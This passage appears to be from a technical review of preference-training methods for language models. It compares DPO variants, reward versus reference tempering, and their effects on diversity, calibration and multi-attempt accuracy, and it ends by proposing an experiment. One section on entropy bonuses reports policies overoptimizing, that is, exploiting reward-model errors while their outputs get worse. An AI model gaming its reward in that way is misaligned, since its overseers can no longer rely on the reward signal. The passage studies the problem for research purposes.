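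They also measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. On GSM8K, models with α below 1 generally did better than DPO. DPO's best sampling temperature was 0.5 for most values of k, while the model with α = 0.8 did best at temperature 1 when k was large. On HumanEval, sharpening made almost no difference at large k, and the flatter model with α = 1.1 did better when k was above 100.

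### Flattening with Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues kept b at 0.1 and raised a. In their first experiment, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct on the helpfulness and harmlessness data with α/β between 1 and 11, so a ran from 0.1 to 1.1. They plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality, including the score from a separate reward model and the win rate on a chatbot benchmark. Raising α gave a better trade-off than sampling from DPO at a higher token-level temperature in all nine combinations. It also beat DPO with sampling rules that exclude improbable tokens in six of them.

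Even at α/β = 11, the output was mostly coherent. The target at that setting raises the reference policy to the power 0.09, which should flatten it so much that nearly all its probability falls on long gibberish. The trained model was evidently far from this target, which is probably why it was still usable.

The second experiment tested repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Slocum and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and drew 128 answers to each problem in a sample of 200 per dataset. They called a GSM8K problem hard if Mistral 7B Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve it. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they used the official difficulty levels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

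| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token-level temperature 1.1 | α/β = 1.1 | α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

The main result, in the fourth row, is that α/β = 1.1 solves about 10 percentage points more of the problems than DPO and 4 points more than DPO at a higher token-level temperature. With at most 200 problems, the 4-point lead amounts to fewer than nine problems. A slightly higher ratio, α/β = 1.2, does worse than DPO. When both methods used min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less probable than the most probable one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

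Flattening lowers the success rate of a single attempt but can help over many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose flattening doubles p from 0.5% to 1% on a hard problem and lowers it from 34% to 24% on an easy one. With one attempt, the 10-point loss outweighs the half-point gain. With 128 attempts, the chance of solving the hard problem rises from 47% to 72%, and the easy one is almost certain to be solved either way. Slocum and colleagues also found that 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 solutions repeated earlier ones. On GSM8K, Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct solutions.

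In their third experiment, Slocum and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to the answers A to D with how often those answers are correct, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions). DPO made this match worse than it was before preference training. Raising α/β improved it, soon beyond the starting model's level, while accuracy stayed about the same. Global tempering should produce both results. But retraining may be unnecessary for this purpose, because each answer is a single letter and one could instead apply a temperature to DPO's probabilities for the four letters. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that token-level temperature works well on such questions.

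They also asked models to respond to 60 political statements. At α/β = 2, agreement with a given statement varied across responses about as much as it did for DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.4, and the text was more coherent than DPO's. The experiment did not compare this spread with the opinions of any population, so it is not a share test.

### Why the two recommendations differ

The largest a in the H-DPO experiments is 0.012 and the smallest in the Soft Preference Learning experiments is 0.1, so the reward power is at least 83 in the first study and at most 10 in the second. Slocum and colleagues mention that models trained with β = 0.1 solved problems substantially better than models trained with β = 0.01, the value in the training recipe they copied. Omura and colleagues used that recipe with β = 0.01, so their DPO baseline may have been weak at mathematics.

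The two studies also use different measures. Sharpening mostly improves the accuracy of nearly deterministic answers, while flattening improves mathematical results on hard problems with many attempts. Where the conditions are similar, the results mostly agree. Flattening hurt on easy and medium GSM8K problems in one study, and sharpening helped on GSM8K in the other. Flattening helped on HumanEval with more than 100 samples and on hard mathematics with 128. Neither study supports a general rule that the target should be sharper or flatter than DPO's.

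### Changing the reference coefficient alone

An appendix to the H-DPO paper contains a small test of reference-only tempering. Omura and colleagues trained DPO with β = 0.009 to see whether lowering β in DPO would work as well as lowering α. This run has the same a as H-DPO with α = 0.9 and differs only in b.

| a | b | Change from a = b = 0.01 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
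| 0.010 | 0.010 | None | 26.40 | 28.77 | 31.83 | 59.63 |
| 0.009 | 0.009 | Reward tempering | 25.13 | 26.37 | 31.93 | 59.53 |
| 0.009 | 0.010 | Global tempering | 28.83 | 29.63 | 32.30 | 60.93 |

From the second row to the third, the reference power rises from 1 to 1.11 while the reward power stays at 111. All four scores improve, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, so a slightly stronger reference may help. But lowering β by a tenth reduced the HumanEval score by 2.4 points, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, so chance may explain much of both differences.

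Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of coefficients in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They looked for the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach a given reward. Their method QEMPO uses the general loss with b = 0, and QEMPO-KL uses it with a > b > 0. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on UltraFeedback for one epoch. They measured diversity as the average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores, and used GPT-4o to rate quality on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. The next table converts their settings to a and b, adds their DPO baseline, and sorts the runs by a − b.

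| a − b | a | b | Reference power | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 40.36 | 6.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 41.79 | 6.30 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 41.71 | 6.48 |
| 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.83 | 41.86 | 6.35 |
| 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 42.90 | 6.54 |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 42.45 | 6.36 |
| 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.71 | 42.52 | 6.43 |
| 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.75 | 42.50 | 6.28 |
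| 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 43.23 | 6.34 |
| 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.63 | 42.91 | 6.34 |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 43.58 | 6.31 |

Three of these runs have a = 0.010. As b falls from 0.010 to 0.006 to 0, diversity rises from 40.36 to 42.45 to 43.58, and quality stays within 0.06 points. Tempering only the reference therefore appears to increase diversity without lowering quality.

The other rows suggest a different explanation, because runs with the same a − b have similar diversity even when their targets are very different. With a = 0.004 and b = 0, the reward power is 250 and the reference has no influence on the target. With a = 0.016 and b = 0.012, the reward power is about 63 and the reference power is 0.75. These two runs have diversity scores of 42.90 and 42.50. At a = 0.001 and b = 0, the reward power is 1,000, so the target should be almost deterministic wherever raters have a clear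 preference. Yet the trained model was slightly more diverse than before preference training, when it scored 41.29.

As explained earlier, a − b sets the margins at the start of training, and a > b gives extra weight to pairs where the reference and the raters disagree, which flattens the policy. One epoch at a low learning rate probably changed the margins little. The Adam optimizer also rescales its steps, so a constant factor in the gradient, such as a, has almost no effect. Under these conditions a − b would determine most of the training behavior, and the exponents of the target would matter little. The comparison at a = 0.010 changes a − b along with b, so its result could come from either the effect of a − b on training or the change in the target.

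Pan and colleagues also compared the methods on four models, and QEMPO had higher diversity and quality than DPO on all four. Soft Preference Learning was less consistent. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered diversity from DPO's 38.0 to 37.2 and quality from 7.80 to 6.71. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the method's separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy. But the QEMPO-KL loss they used is the Soft Preference Learning loss with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, so the separate treatment cannot explain why the two methods gave different results.

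In the test of reference-only tempering described earlier, Chen and colleagues covered a wider range of b, but their measurements do not show the trained policy's exponents.

### The strength and choice of the reference

Earlier work varied the weight of the reference within ordinary DPO. For *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B on UltraFeedback with five values of β. Varying β is reward tempering. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

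| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

Ranking accuracy rises at every step, as it should when b falls. Win rate peaks and then drops, although if the reward is right, a smaller β cannot lower the expected reward of the ideal target. The drop may come from errors in the learned preferences or from damage to the model's general writing ability. Liu and colleagues found that training with a small β sharply lowered the probability of a few tokens, especially the end token, and made responses longer.

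They also trained Mistral without a reference. The best such run scored 12.84%, compared with 16.25% for DPO, and its responses were about twice as long. This comparison does not isolate the effect of b, because a also changed. The best a was 100 without the reference and 0.01 with it. At a = 100 the target is close to uniform over all strings, so training must again have stopped far from its target to produce a usable model. The loss acts more like a ranking rule at this setting. A log-probability gap of 1 gives a margin of 100, so only pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, or almost ties, have a noticeable gradient. That may be why ranking accuracy reached 69.7%.

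Replacing the reference had larger effects than reweighting it. With Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as the reference, which scored 20.55%, the Mistral model's win rate rose to 20.25%, and the best β was 1 instead of 0.01. At β = 1 the target stays fairly close to the reference, so the trained model may have gained mainly by imitating a better model. Llama 3 70B was much stronger, at 34.40%, but it was a less useful reference for the Mistral model, which scored 15.37% with it. It helped Tulu 2 slightly, to 11.17%. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 did worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, for instance by coming from the same family.

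### A separate β for each pair

ε-DPO, the method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimates how the policy's log-odds for the preferred response would change if β were slightly lower or higher. If a lower β would raise these log-odds, the pair gets a lower β, and if a higher β would raise them, it gets a higher one. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

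On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Published results for the same setting are 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for a method that adapts β to whole batches, and up to 43.5% for one that updates the reference during training. On Mistral 7B Instruct, ε-DPO reached 35.6% and DPO reached 26.8%. In separate tests with Gemma 2 2B, the method that updates the reference moved the policy further from the original model and could not match ε-DPO at the same KL divergence.

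ε-DPO tests only reward tempering. The general level of β can also drift during training, so part of the gain may come from a better average β. A DPO run at that average would show how much the adjustment of individual pairs contributes.

### Online training without a reference

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares an entropy bonus with the usual KL penalty in online training, where the model generates new responses, a reward model scores them, and no fixed dataset limits how far the policy can drift. The paper trains Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. It divides the bonus by response length to remove the incentive to write longer responses.

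At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty was stable, but every model trained with the entropy bonus overoptimized, meaning it exploited errors in the reward model while its summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved with the bonus, but about as much with neither a bonus nor a penalty. The 2.8B model never improved on its starting point, even at half that rate, while the 6.9B model was stable at 10⁻⁷. Each setting had only one run, so this odd pattern across sizes may be due to chance.

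According to the paper, a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus has no such pull, and it rewards a response more as the response becomes less probable. The experiments tested this explanation by penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it. The penalty prevented overoptimization in the smallest model with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, but no coefficient worked for the 2.8B model. The entropy bonus therefore contributed to overoptimization in at least one case, but removing it does not always prevent the problem.

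Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained Qwen2.5 7B online on 12,000 mathematics questions. Entropy grew too much and the reward fell sharply. Training became stable once they applied the entropy term only to correct outputs. QEMPO then matched standard RLHF on single attempts and did better over many attempts, especially on harder questions. Applying this fix requires a way to check answers, which most preference data do not provide.

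### An experiment that would separate the exponents

To measure the reference power directly, one could use prompts with a short, fixed list of allowed responses, so that every probability is easy to compute. Simulated raters with a known reward would label each pair many times, and the reference would favour some responses for reasons unrelated to the reward. After training, a regression over all pairs would estimate u and v in

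log[π(A)/π(B)] = u · log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + v · (r(A) − r(B)).

At the target, u = b/a and v = 1/a. With a fixed at 0.5 and b set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, u should be 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, while v stays at 2. The policy starts at the reference, so in a run that stops early, u would still be close to 1 whatever the value of b, and v would be below 2.

Two controls would distinguish the effects of the target from those of the training path. The first compares two runs with equal a − b but different ratios, such as (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.75), for which u should be 0.5 and 0.75. The second repeats each run from a different starting policy with the same reference, since the starting policy should stop affecting the result once training reaches the target. Running the same grid on ordinary text, with several seeds per setting, would then test whether the reference power matters at the training lengths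 developers use. These runs would report response length alongside win rate and diversity.
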